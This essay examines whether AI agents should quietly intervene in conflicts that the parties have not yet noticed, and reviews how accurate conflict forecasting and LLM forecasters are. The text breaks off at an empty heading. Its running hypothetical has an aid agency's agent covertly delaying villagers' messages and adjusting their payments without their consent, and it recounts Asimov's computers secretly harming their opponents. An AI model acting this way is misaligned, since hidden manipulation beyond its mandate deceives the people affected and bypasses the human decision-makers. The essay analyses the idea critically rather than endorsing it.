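# Should AI systems intervene in human conflicts before the parties perceive them?

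## What is proposed, and the terms needed to judge it

Conflict early warning is the practice of estimating where violence is likely, so that someone can act before it starts. An early-warning system is a procedure for making these estimates regularly. Sweijs and Teer (2022), in *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems*, describe a first push to build such systems in the 1970s and early 1980s and a second after the genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia. In these systems, people read the warning and decide what to do. An AI agent is an AI system that can take steps in the world, such as sending messages or making payments. It could act on an estimate without waiting for a person to decide, while the people concerned still see nothing to quarrel over.

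In an invented case, a herding village and a farming village share a weekly market and trade peacefully. An aid agency runs the phone service the villagers use to send messages and pay each other, and an AI agent operates inside it. The agent calculates from rainfall, prices and planting plans that the farmers' new fields will block the herders' path to the river in the coming dry season. It puts the risk of fighting within six months at 30%. Nobody in either village has noticed the problem. The agent could lower the risk quietly, in ways the villagers would take for ordinary service. It could delay a sharp message about a late payment until tempers cool, add a small bonus for livestock sold before the river drops, or introduce a farmer who needs manure to a herder who needs somewhere to camp.

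Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict" contains an early version of the idea. In it, computers run the world's economy so well that people no longer need to fight. The computers also harm a few of their opponents, and hide the reason so that people won't become angry and resist. The story ends with two characters discussing whether this is for the best.

Commercial agents already do some of what the village case requires, for people who sign up for them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes the company's Dots as assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a small version of the village case, a Dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots keep working after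 the user closes the app and will soon have their own email addresses. Meta's rival agent, Muse, can order groceries or telephone customer service (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). People in the US and Canada set up more than 10 million Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). But a Dot works for the person who set it up, and in OpenAI's refund example it waits for that person's approval, whereas the villagers did not set up the agency's agent and are not asked to approve anything.

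### Early, hidden and without consent

The agent's plan is early, it is hidden, and the people it affects have not agreed to it. Each of these features can occur without the others, though they are easy to treat as one because the village case has all three.

Early action can be open and agreed. For example, the agent could tell both village councils during the rains what it has calculated about the river path, and offer to help them plan a new one. Early action can also be open but unrequested. The aid agency could dig a second water point without consulting anyone and put up a sign explaining why.

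Secret action can come late, as when governments already at war open back channels that their own soldiers know nothing about. Parties can even give a kind of consent to secret action. The two councils could vote to let the agent make small changes for a year and report them only at the end, much as patients in a drug trial agree not to know which pill they are taking. Action without consent can be both late and open, as when a foreign force enters a civil war against the wishes of both sides.

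It also matters what is secret. The European Union keeps secret which countries it has marked for preventive attention, although much of what it then does there, such as development aid, is visible to anyone. Sweijs and Teer recommend a "closed" warning system because somebody who wants violence could read the warning and act on it. That is a reason to hide a forecast from people who might use it to cause violence, but it does not justify hiding an intervention from the people whose lives it changes. In the village case, the herders can see the bonus for early sales but not its purpose. This makes the bonus covert action, which here means action whose existence, author or purpose is hidden from the people it is meant to influence.

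Evidence for one feature is therefore not evidence for the others. If early mediation turns out to save lives, that supports acting early but leaves open whether the mediator should have kept it secret.

### What "before the parties perceive it" means

A scheme from organisation theory gives this phrase a fixed meaning. Louis Pondy (1967), in *Organizational Conflict*, divided a conflict episode into five stages:

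- **Latent conflict** is the underlying condition. Here, two villages will need the same strip of land in the same month.
- **Perceived conflict** begins when somebody involved notices.
- **Felt conflict** is a matter of emotion. People can know that they disagree without being tense or hostile about it, and a herder may look at the new fields and think only that the path will have to move.
- **Manifest conflict** is behaviour. People knowingly block one another's goals, by anything from sullen rule-following to open violence.
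- **Aftermath** is whatever the episode leaves behind, and it shapes the next one.

The proposal is for AI systems to intervene while a conflict is latent, when the parties have not noticed the clash of interests or do not yet regard it as a conflict. Pondy observed that most programmes for resolving conflict intervene later, when people already know of a conflict, or feel it, and might begin to act on it.

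He also explained why a real clash can go unnoticed. People push mildly threatening conflicts out of their minds, and organisations have more conflicts than they have time to handle, so they attend mostly to those with a routine solution. This is probably the best reason to use an AI agent, since software that checks every payment and rainfall record is not limited by attention in the same way.

Other parts of the scheme weaken the case for quiet intervention. One stage does not automatically lead to the next. The parties may never perceive a latent conflict, or may perceive it and settle it themselves, so an agent that correctly identifies one cannot conclude that a fight will follow. Pondy also warned that when a conflict is suppressed without being resolved, the underlying conditions may worsen and "explode in more serious form". The bonus for early livestock sales has this weakness, because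 it gets the villages through one dry season but leaves the path closed the next year.

Telling people about a conflict isn't always safe either. Pondy argued that better communication can clear up a quarrel that rests on a misunderstanding, but may only make matters worse where the parties' real positions are opposed. Consent is also difficult to get, because asking the villagers whether they want help with the river path tells them there is a problem with it, which moves the conflict from latent to perceived. They can agree in advance to general help, but they can't agree to this particular intervention without learning what it is for.

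Pondy wrote about departments, managers and trade unions, among whom violence is rare. His stages can be used to describe conflicts between the villages, but not to estimate how often latent ones turn into fighting.

Forecasters use the word "latent" more loosely. Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, describe four phases of conflict risk. They call the risk latent in the first phase, when only slow-moving conditions separate dangerous countries from safe ones. In the second phase a specific conflict begins to take shape, the third is the conflict itself, and the fourth is a post-conflict phase in which relapse is common. These phases describe the risk of violence, so people may have been complaining about one another for a generation while that risk is still latent. "Before violence" therefore covers much more than "before the parties perceive it", and nearly all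 the evidence from political violence concerns the wider category.

### From data to response

In existing systems, a forecast passes through several people before anyone acts on it, but software already handles the early steps. *ViEWS*, by Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, describes a public system that has issued monthly forecasts for Africa since June 2018, covering up to 36 months ahead. Scripts collect the data, fit several dozen statistical models, combine the results into a probability of violence for each country and each cell of a grid laid over the map, and publish the forecasts.

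Sweijs and Teer propose that when a risk crosses a threshold officials fixed in advance, an analyst should write a short, clear warning and a credible source should take it to the decision-makers. The decision-makers should then debate whether to act, with outside experts and local people taking part. If they decide to act, frontline staff and local partners should carry out a plan.

*Improving the EU conflict early warning system for more effective prevention*, published by the European Union's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), describes an example of this chain. In the Union's system, a statistical index first ranks countries by their risk of violence over the next one to four years, using public data on factors such as repression, inequality and infant mortality. Intelligence staff and regional experts add what the index misses, such as a newly formed military alliance. Senior managers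 then choose 10 cases from a list of 20, weighing the Union's political interests and leverage. Missions visit those countries and work out preventive measures, from mediation to youth employment schemes.

After that, the process tends to break down. EUISS reports that the Union's delegations usually get no extra budget for prevention and have no binding duty to follow the recommendations. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues call the general problem the "warning-response gap". They attribute it to causes including ambiguous mandates, unclear triggers for action, and decision-makers who want more certainty before they act.

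The agent in the village case handles every step after the forecast. It interprets the number, chooses a response and carries it out, possibly within seconds, which eliminates both the gap and the debate. Sweijs and Teer want a distinct stage for discussion partly to guard against ill-judged early action, and local people can also object at that stage. In a less drastic arrangement, an agent could draft the warning and leave the decision to a person, or it could act alone but only from a list of measures that both councils had approved.

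### What counts as fighting

A 30% risk of fighting has no clear meaning until someone specifies what counts as fighting, where, and by when. In *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems*, Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024) found that systems differ considerably in their key parameters but largely agree on which countries are at highest risk. Much of the underlying data comes from two projects that count different things.

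The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records a conflict when armed force between two sides kills at least 25 people in a calendar year, and classifies it as a war when the deaths reach 1,000. UCDP separates state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government, from non-state conflict between two organised groups. It classifies the deliberate killing of civilians separately, as one-sided violence. Its definition of arms includes sticks, stones and fire. Uppsala University's 2026 press release, *UCDP*, reports 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, 13 of them wars.

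Fighting between the two villages would count as non-state conflict if it killed enough people in a year. A clash with nine deaths would fall below that threshold, but it could still appear in the monthly data that UCDP releases for forecasters, where an event needs only one direct death to be included.

ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) counts events, sets no minimum number of deaths, and publishes weekly. Its six event types include battles, explosions, riots, peaceful protests, and "strategic developments" such as arrests and peace agreements. If a mob burned down a market stall and hurt nobody, ACLED could record the incident, but UCDP would not. Both projects record what Pondy calls manifest conflict, though ACLED's threshold is much lower. Neither records whether the parties perceive a conflict, so a model trained on such data can be used to estimate the risk of violence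 but not to determine whether the villagers already perceive a conflict.

### Onset, incidence and the ways to be wrong

Onset is the start of violence in a place that had been peaceful for a stated time. Incidence is the presence of violence in a period, whether new or continuing. Forecasting incidence is fairly easy, because a country at war this year will usually be at war next year. The village case is about onset. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) isolate onset by counting only the first month with a death and dropping the later months of the same conflict.

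Suppose an early-warning system covers 100 pairs of villages that have been peaceful for the past two years, and someone checks a year later what happened. The numbers are invented.

| | Fighting broke out | Peace held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| No warning | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which fighting breaks out, 10 out of 100, or 10%. The true positive rate is the share of outbreaks that the system warned of, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of peaceful cases in which the system wrongly gave a warning, 18 out of 90, or 20%. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by fighting, 8 out of 26, or about 31%.

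People often confuse the last two. A false positive rate of 20% sounds as though one warning in five is false, but in the table more than two-thirds of the warnings (18 of 26) are false. Even specialists make this mistake. In their 2016 article, Mueller and Rauh describe the false positive rate as the share of warnings that did not materialise, but that share is 100% minus the precision.

The agent's own 30% estimate is close to the precision in the table and can be read in a similar way. If the estimate is sound, about 30 of every 100 pairs of villages with that figure will fight if nobody intervenes. An agent that intervenes in every case will also alter the messages and payments of people in the other 70 pairs, who would not have fought anyway.

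A base rate of 10% is high. Civil war breaks out in roughly 2% of country-years, according to Mueller and Rauh (2016), and the rate depends heavily on recent history. In a 2021 paper, they estimated the monthly risk of renewed deadly violence at close to 40% just after fighting stops, 0.5% after two years of peace, and about 0.2% after ten. Villages that trade peacefully presumably belong near the bottom of that range, and the rarer the event, the larger the share of warnings that are false.

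A system raises a warning when the risk it estimates reaches a set cutoff. A lower cutoff misses fewer outbreaks but gives more false alarms. Statistics alone can't determine the right cutoff, because that depends on how bad a missed outbreak is compared with a needless intervention. According to EUISS, the developers of the EU's index chose to err towards false alarms. That choice is defensible because experts and senior managers review the results before anyone acts. The same cutoff would be much harder to defend in an agent that acts on every warning it produces.

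## How well political violence has been forecast

An estimated 30% risk of fighting is a reason to act only if similar estimates have been accurate in the past. Several published forecasts of war and political upheaval are now old enough for researchers and their critics to compare them with what happened. Their accuracy ranges from impressive to barely better than chance. Much of the difference comes from what the forecasters tried to predict, since it is far easier to predict that a war will continue than that one will begin.

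### Instability two years ahead

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency, built one of the best-known models. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes how it works and how it was tested. The model forecasts the onset of "instability", which covers civil wars that kill at least 1,000 people in total, genocides, and regime changes such as the overthrow of a democracy or the collapse of a state. The paper counts 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, with instability beginning in 1.9% of about 7,500 country-years. Of these episodes, 44 involved only a regime change, sometimes with little bloodshed.

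These events are so rare that a forecaster who always predicts peace will be right 98% of the time. Goldstone and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each onset with three stable countries from the same region and year. Using data from two years before the onset, they looked for the factors that best distinguished the two groups and settled on four: regime type, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring states had major armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were over 30 times higher in a partial democracy split between uncompromising factions than in a full autocracy. More complicated methods, including neural networks, did not predict instability substantially better.

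They then tested how well the model would have forecast instability from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they re-estimated the model from earlier data only, ranked every country that was not already unstable, and treated the top fifth as warnings. Of the 21 onsets, 18 (86%) happened in countries in the top fifth. The top fifth also included 233 country-years without an onset, or 19% of all such country-years, so only about 7% of the warnings were right.

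This test on past events was easier than a real forecast. The analyst used only earlier data to set the weights, but Goldstone and colleagues had picked the four variables using data that ran to 2003, which covers most of the test period. Four of the onsets entered their dataset only after they had built the model. Three of those four were also in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

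When the model used data from four years before each onset instead of two, its accuracy fell only from a little over 80% to 75%. Infant mortality and political institutions usually change slowly, so a model that relies on them can identify fragile countries but can't explain why trouble comes in one year and not another.

The model's accuracy did not last. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tested it on other periods and found that its predictive power had peaked in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. It did relatively poorly in more recent years, and the Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, account for only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants software to act on such a model unsupervised, because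 a model can pass a reasonable test and then get worse. With only two or three onsets a year worldwide, it may take many years to confirm the decline.

### A forecast published in advance

In 2011, researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published the probability of civil war in every country for every year up to 2050. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues, 2013) describes their method. They classified each country in each year as having no internal armed conflict, a minor one, or a major one with at least 1,000 deaths. They used data from 1970 to 2009 to estimate how likely countries were to move between these categories, given their population, infant mortality, education, oil, ethnic divisions and neighbours. They then simulated the future year by year, with each simulated war raising the later risk for that country and those around it.

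The target is incidence, so a war already under way counts as a success if the model gave it a high probability. Before publishing, they tested the method by using data up to 2000 to predict the years 2007 to 2009. With a probability cutoff of 30%, the model correctly flagged 79% of cases with conflict and wrongly flagged 8.5% of those without. They also reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.937. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with conflict than to a randomly chosen case without, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

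In *Can We Predict Civil War?* (2021), Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, two of whom were on the original team, compared the forecasts with the first nine years of events.

| Period | Cutoff | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009, test before publication | 30% | 79% | 8.5% |
| 2010–2018, after publication | 30% | nearly 70% | 3.5% |
| 2010–2018, after publication | 50% | 30% | 0.6% |

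At the 30% cutoff, the model caught fewer wars and gave fewer false alarms than the earlier test had suggested. Both would happen if the estimated risks were a little too low everywhere. That's plausible, because the simulations had projected that the share of countries in conflict would fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050.

The model was right that Sri Lanka's war would end and that Burkina Faso would have a conflict in 2015. It also identified most of the minor conflicts that later grew into major ones. It missed the wars in Libya and Syria in 2011. It could not account for protests spreading across borders, and Nygård and colleagues say that it does worse on wars that follow political upheaval.

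*Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021), the journal version of the same check, adds that the model did worse on low-level conflict than on major war and missed some broad regional shifts. The weakness on low-level conflict matters for early action because many wars start small. Bowlsby and colleagues also examined the 2013 forecast and found problems similar to those of the Task Force model.

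### How VIEWS makes a forecast

PRIO and Uppsala University run VIEWS (the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System), a public system with monthly forecasts for Africa and country forecasts that now cover the world. *ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes a revised version that gave the probability, for each country and month, that state-based fighting would kill at least 25 people. It also gave the probability of at least one death in each cell of a map grid, with cells about 55 kilometres across. It made the same forecasts for fighting between non-state groups and for the killing of civilians.

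The country forecasts combined 16 models. Some used slow-moving facts such as political institutions, poverty and population, which the developers expected to matter most in forecasts a couple of years ahead. Others used data that change from month to month, such as protests, elections, coups, drought, and the monthly warnings from the International Crisis Group, a conflict-monitoring organisation. Another group used records of how many people had been killed, how long ago, and what violence had occurred in neighbouring countries.

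Most of the models were random forests, each a collection of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone died in fighting last month or whether infant mortality is above a certain level. The trees differ because each uses a random part of the data, and the forecast is roughly the share of trees that predict violence. The developers fitted every model separately for each distance into the future. To forecast six months ahead, for example, they matched each country's data for a given month with whether it had fighting six months later.

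The developers then fitted the models to data from 1990 to 2012 and gave more weight to those that predicted 2013 to 2015 well. They used 2016 to 2018 as a final test, and kept a model only if it did not make the combined forecast noticeably worse. One model was designed to predict only onset. It was poor at predicting incidence, but the developers kept it because it improved the combined forecast of new or returning conflicts.

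They made these changes because the first version of VIEWS had consistently overestimated the risk that conflicts would continue, as in Sudan in 2017 and 2018, and underestimated the risk in countries that had been peaceful. It missed several conflicts in countries with little recent violence, such as Eritrea. Hegre and colleagues report that the forecasts they published between July 2018 and December 2019 did well compared with their earlier tests on 2015 to 2017.

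### Can the models beat a forecast of no change?

A no-change forecast predicts that the near future will look like the recent past. It needs no theory and almost no computing, so a complicated model should at least outperform it.

In 2020 the VIEWS team held a forecasting competition, with rules described in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022). By September 2020 each team had to predict how the number of deaths would change in each month from October 2020 to March 2021, for African countries and for grid cells. Because those months had not happened yet, no team could adjust its model to fit them.

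In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report that a no-change forecast beat most of the models on common measures of accuracy. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of violence in previously peaceful places. Vesco and colleagues had earlier been more positive, writing that the models could predict changes in deaths better than a baseline model and that a combination of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because the baselines differed and the ranking depended on how the organisers measured error.

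The no-change forecast has a large built-in advantage. Nobody dies in state-based fighting in 87% of country-months or 99% of grid-cell months. When one peaceful month follows another, the no-change forecast has no error, while a model that allows for a small risk has a small error. But the no-change forecast can never warn of a new war. A model with a higher average error could still be useful for early warning, but average error doesn't measure that.

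For their next challenge, the organisers asked for probabilities instead of single numbers. A 1% chance of 100 deaths has the same average as the certainty of one death, but an aid agency would prepare for them differently. Thirteen teams submitted a range of possible death tolls for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

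CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

Here y is the number of people who died, and F(x) is the forecast probability that the number would be x or lower. The term 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the squared difference between F(x) and 1(x ≥ y) over all possible death tolls. A perfect forecast scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

This is an improvement on scoring single numbers, but it still gives very little credit for knowing about a small risk of a new war. Suppose that fighting in some country will kill either nobody or exactly 100 people next month, and the true probability of the 100 deaths is p. A forecaster who always predicts zero deaths has an error of 0 if the month is peaceful and 100 if it is violent, which averages 100p. A forecaster who reports the true risk has an error of 100p² in a peaceful month and 100(1 − p)² in a violent one, which averages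 100p(1 − p). Knowing the exact risk therefore reduces the average error by the fraction p. The reduction is half in a continuing war where p is 50%, but only 1% in a peaceful country where p is 1%, which would be too small to notice in an average that also includes Ukraine and Sudan.

In February 2025, PRIO reported that one of the organisers' own benchmarks, Conflictology, was leading the rankings for both countries and grid cells. Conflictology takes the number of deaths in each of a country's last 12 months and treats those 12 numbers as equally likely outcomes for each future month. It therefore gives no chance of an outbreak in a country that has had no deaths for a year.

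The organisers added this benchmark after the teams started work, so they did not use it to rank the entries, though one team had built its entry on the same idea from the start. Two entries were close behind the benchmark at country level. These standings also cover only part of the year. The organisers planned a full evaluation, with a panel of outside experts, for after the forecasting period ended in June 2025.

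PRIO uses a simpler test in its publicity. A press release (PRIO, 2025) credits VIEWS with identifying seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. It doesn't report how many of them were also on the previous year's list. Without that comparison, seven out of ten could reflect forecasting skill or only that the worst wars tend to last more than a year. The forecast for 2026 has the same problem, because every place it names already had an armed conflict: Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Somalia, Syria, Yemen and Burkina Faso.

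The predicted death tolls are a better test, because in these VIEWS departs from the recent past. It forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, compared with 59,600 recorded in 2025 by the time of the forecast. Its projected death toll for Sudan in 2026 more than doubled within a month as the situation there deteriorated. That revision is useful to an aid agency already working in Sudan, but it also shows how much the forecasts depend on violence that has already begun.

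### Why continuing wars are easier to predict than new ones

An invented example shows how a forecast can score well and still miss every new war. Suppose 15 out of 100 countries are at war this year, about the real proportion in 2009. Next year, 13 of those wars continue, two end, and two new ones break out in other countries. A no-change forecast catches the 13 continuing wars but misses both new ones, so its true positive rate is 87%. It also wrongly predicts war in two of the 85 countries at peace that year, a false positive rate of 2.4%. Both rates are better than those PRIO's researchers reported for their forecast to 2050, although theirs looked up to nine years ahead and this one looks only one year ahead.

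Past violence predicts future violence well because, as Mueller and Rauh estimated in their 2021 paper, the risk of renewed killing falls steeply once fighting stops. A model can separate most dangerous countries from most safe ones using only the date of the last death. Among countries that have been peaceful for a decade, that date no longer helps, and the model has to rely on weaker evidence.

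Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, measured how much that other evidence adds. They studied communal violence in West Africa. The best-known example is clashes between farmers and herders, so their work is close to the village case. They divided the region into cells about 55 kilometres wide and used data from 2012 to 2019 to predict which cells would have violence in each quarter of 2020. About 6% of the cells had violence each quarter.

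They gave their model different sets of data, including environmental data (rainfall, soil moisture, vegetation and farming conditions), data on government (such as trust in traditional leaders and how remote a place was), and data on past violence. When they left out past violence, the environmental data improved the forecasts, and so, to a lesser degree, did the data on government. Once they included past violence, neither of the other sets made any real difference. The gap between the models was often smaller than the variation between two runs of the same model.

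Their explanation is that past violence already reflects its causes. If a land shortage led to fighting in one district but not in another, the record of fighting contains most of what a forecaster could learn from measuring the land. They point out that this doesn't help with new conflicts, which have no record, and advise treating forecasts as assessments of risk, not statements about what will happen.

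The agent in the village case is in this position. It has data on rainfall, prices and planting plans, but no record of past violence to use in a forecast. Mittermaier and Gottwick's result doesn't prove that such data are useless there, because their score pools all the cells, including those with a long history of violence. Rainfall might still help to rank the peaceful cells, but their study gives no evidence that it does.

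People who use these systems have noticed the same limit. ACLED, which counts conflict events, has a forecasting model called CAST that predicts organised political violence up to six months ahead. It combines ACLED's event data with indicators such as infant mortality and whether peace talks have taken place. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) reports that CAST correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023. The forecast was exact, but criminal factions had already been fighting in Ceará, and a single month doesn't show how often CAST is right.

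The same article quotes Corrado Scognamillo, who works in the crisis-risk unit of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). He says his team finds only three public models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only when strife is already under way. In his view, all the models appear unreliable at predicting the onset of a new conflict. This is one user's opinion, unsupported by published scores, but the competition results are consistent with it. He was discussing specialised models, and general-purpose AI systems may do better or worse.

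### Predicting violence in Liberian villages

A study in Liberia comes closer than country-level forecasts to the case of two villages and a river path. For *Predicting Local Violence* (2014), Blair, Blattman and Hartman surveyed residents and leaders in 242 rural towns and villages about events in 2008, 2010 and 2012. They asked about seven kinds of violence, including murder, rape, lynchings of suspected witches and clashes between ethnic groups. They used the 2008 answers to build models that predicted violence in 2010, then wrote down their forecasts for 2012 before collecting that year's data.

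The best model used only five of the 56 measured risk factors, and repeated violence in the same villages did not explain its accuracy. It reportedly predicted up to 88% of the violence in 2012, with about 4.5 false alarms for every correct warning.

The model caught 88% of the villages that reported violence, but it gave warnings for about 80% of all villages. Forty of the 242 villages reported violence in 2012, so catching 88% of them means about 35 correct warnings. At 4.5 false alarms for each correct warning, there were also about 158 false alarms, for a total of roughly 193 warnings. Choosing 80% of the villages at random would have caught about 80% of those with violence. About 18% of the model's warnings were correct, compared with the 16.5% of all villages that reported violence.

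That result comes from the model's most cautious setting, which the researchers chose in order to miss as little violence as possible. A fairer summary is the AUC, which covers all possible cutoffs. For this forecast it was 0.65, clearly better than chance but far below the 0.937 that PRIO's researchers reported for countries. The published version of the study, *Predicting local violence* (Blair, Blattman and Hartman, 2017), reports AUCs from 0.65 to 0.74, depending on which kinds of violence are counted.

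The two AUC figures measure performance on different tasks. A model can raise its AUC for countries by predicting wars that were already going on, and by the easy task of ranking stable, wealthy countries below ones with a recent civil war. The Liberian villages were much more alike. County officials had nominated them for a programme on settling disputes because they seemed more dispute-prone than others, which removed many of the easy cases.

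In Liberia, ethnic divisions predicted violence well, but poverty and economic shocks did not. This is a problem for the agent in the village case, which relies on economic and environmental data. The researchers were surprised to find that violence was more likely where minority and majority groups shared power in local government, though they warn that this does not show that power-sharing causes violence.

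Fighting between two groups, which the agent is meant to prevent, was also very rare. Only three of the 242 communities reported a violent confrontation between ethnic groups in 2012. Blair and colleagues combined all seven kinds of violence partly because the separate kinds were too rare to analyse well. Their scores mostly reflect how well they predicted trials by ordeal and crimes such as rape, and three clashes are far too few to show whether anyone could have predicted them.

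### What this means for conflicts nobody has noticed

Latent conflicts are probably harder to forecast than the onsets used in these tests. Before an onset, a country can go ten years without a death in fighting while its people march, strike, boycott elections and denounce one another on the radio. A forecaster can use all of this, and VIEWS uses some of it, such as the data on protests. When the parties have not noticed a conflict, there are no protests over it to count. No one has measured how much less accurate forecasts are for such conflicts, because the main datasets don't record what the parties perceive.

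The best evidence on the other side comes from Mueller and Rauh, who forecast the onset of conflict using the text of 3.8 million newspaper articles. Software sorted the words into topics according to which ones tend to appear together, and measured how much of the news about each country dealt with each topic. A random forest combined these figures with each country's history of conflict. Mueller and Rauh found that it could give useful forecasts even for the hard cases, where there had been no recent violence.

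This finding may also apply to conflicts that nobody has perceived yet, even though newspapers mostly report what somebody has already noticed. Several of the topics were linked to a lower risk of conflict, and these became more important in the hard cases. A fall in coverage of such a topic might be a warning sign even if no article mentions a dispute. An agent with access to messages and payments might find similar signs between two villages. None of the forecasts described here used such data, so there is no track record to support a figure such as 30%.

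Scognamillo gives a reason to expect the problem to persist even with more data. He argues that the available data often miss what sets off a crisis, and that growing inequality might be less dangerous than a change in how people perceive it. If he's right, what matters most for an outbreak is often the moment when people begin to perceive a latent conflict. An agent that intervenes before that moment has to predict both the change in perception and what people will do afterwards.

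### Is a ranking enough?

Many forecasters accept that they can't predict dates but argue that this matters little. Nygård and colleagues say their model can often predict that a war will occur but not when, and they still consider it good enough for prevention. Much preventive work takes years, so an organisation deciding where to train judges or support local mediators mainly needs to know which countries are fragile.

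In the Task Force model's test on 1995 to 2004, 14 of the 21 onsets happened in the tenth of stable countries with the highest estimated risk. An organisation working only in those countries would have been present before two-thirds of the outbreaks. Goldstone and colleagues also estimated that almost half of the countries that enter the top tenth have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. The test results fit these estimates well, since 14 onsets in about 125 country-years is a risk of roughly 11% a year, or about 45% over five years and 70% over ten.

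A warning that looks false after two years may therefore prove right after eight. Some of the other false alarms may be countries where somebody prevented a war, which a table of hits and misses can't show. These are good reasons not to dismiss a ranking just because most of the countries on it stay peaceful in any one year. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the model performed best in the decade these figures come from, which weakens the argument somewhat.

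The argument works for measures that take a long time and do some good even if no war was coming. In the village case, a second water point would be useful in any dry season, and the aid agency could decide to build it because villages in that district are at higher risk than others. But holding back an angry message about a late payment helps only if these two villages are heading for a fight and the message would arrive at a moment when it could set one off. The agent can't learn either of those things from a ranking of districts or countries.

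## Whether general-purpose AI models forecast conflict better

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read about a particular dispute and reason about it. That might help predict whether two specific villages are heading for a fight, which a ranking of districts doesn't show. The best forecasting systems built on language models improved enough in 2026 to match top human forecasters on general questions about politics, business and world events. There have been fewer tests on armed conflict, mostly with older models, and the results are much less encouraging.

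### How a language model makes a forecast

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs 65 simple forecasting bots of its own. Suppose the question is whether anyone will die in a clash between herders and farmers in a certain district before June. A typical bot would go through these steps:

1. It searches the internet for recent news about the question.
2. It puts the question, the exact conditions for a "yes", the date and a summary of the news into a prompt of about 30 lines.
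3. The model writes down how much time is left, what the answer will be if nothing changes, one way events could lead to "no" and one way they could lead to "yes". It then gives a probability.
4. The bot runs the same prompt five times in all and submits a combination of the five probabilities.

Repeating a forecast reduces random differences between runs, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Metaculus also tells the model to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions, but it makes the model less likely to warn of violence in a peaceful place.

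The most successful systems do more research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes one from the company Cassi AI. The system first breaks the question into sub-questions, which for the herders and farmers might include whether anyone has blocked the path before and how much rain is expected. It searches for material on each and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability.

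The extra work seems to improve results. In earlier Metaculus tournaments, at least one of the platform's simple bots usually finished in the top ten, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173.

### The match with superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI systems on ForecastBench, an ongoing test with two kinds of yes-or-no question. "Dataset questions" come from regularly updated statistics such as share prices. "Market questions" come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events.

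ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of fighting scores 0.09 if peace holds and 0.49 if fighting breaks out. The Institute adjusts these scores for question difficulty and converts them to an index on which 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50.

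In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters in overall accuracy. Cassi's system was at the top, with a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Two systems from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it, and the lower p-values fit it less well. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

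The comparison still relies on predictions that superforecasters made in July 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered other questions since then. The Institute uses a statistical adjustment to account for the different questions, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December.

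ForecastBench covers conflict among other subjects, and some of its dataset questions use ACLED's event counts. Its original templates included, for example, a question on whether a country would have more battles in a 30-day period than its monthly average over the past year. If the country had no battles in that year, a single battle would make the answer yes, so the question is about onset. For a country already at war, the question is only whether the fighting will get worse. The July results combine such questions with others about interest rates, share prices and Wikipedia pages, and include no separate score for conflict or for onset in peaceful places.

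### Objections to the comparison

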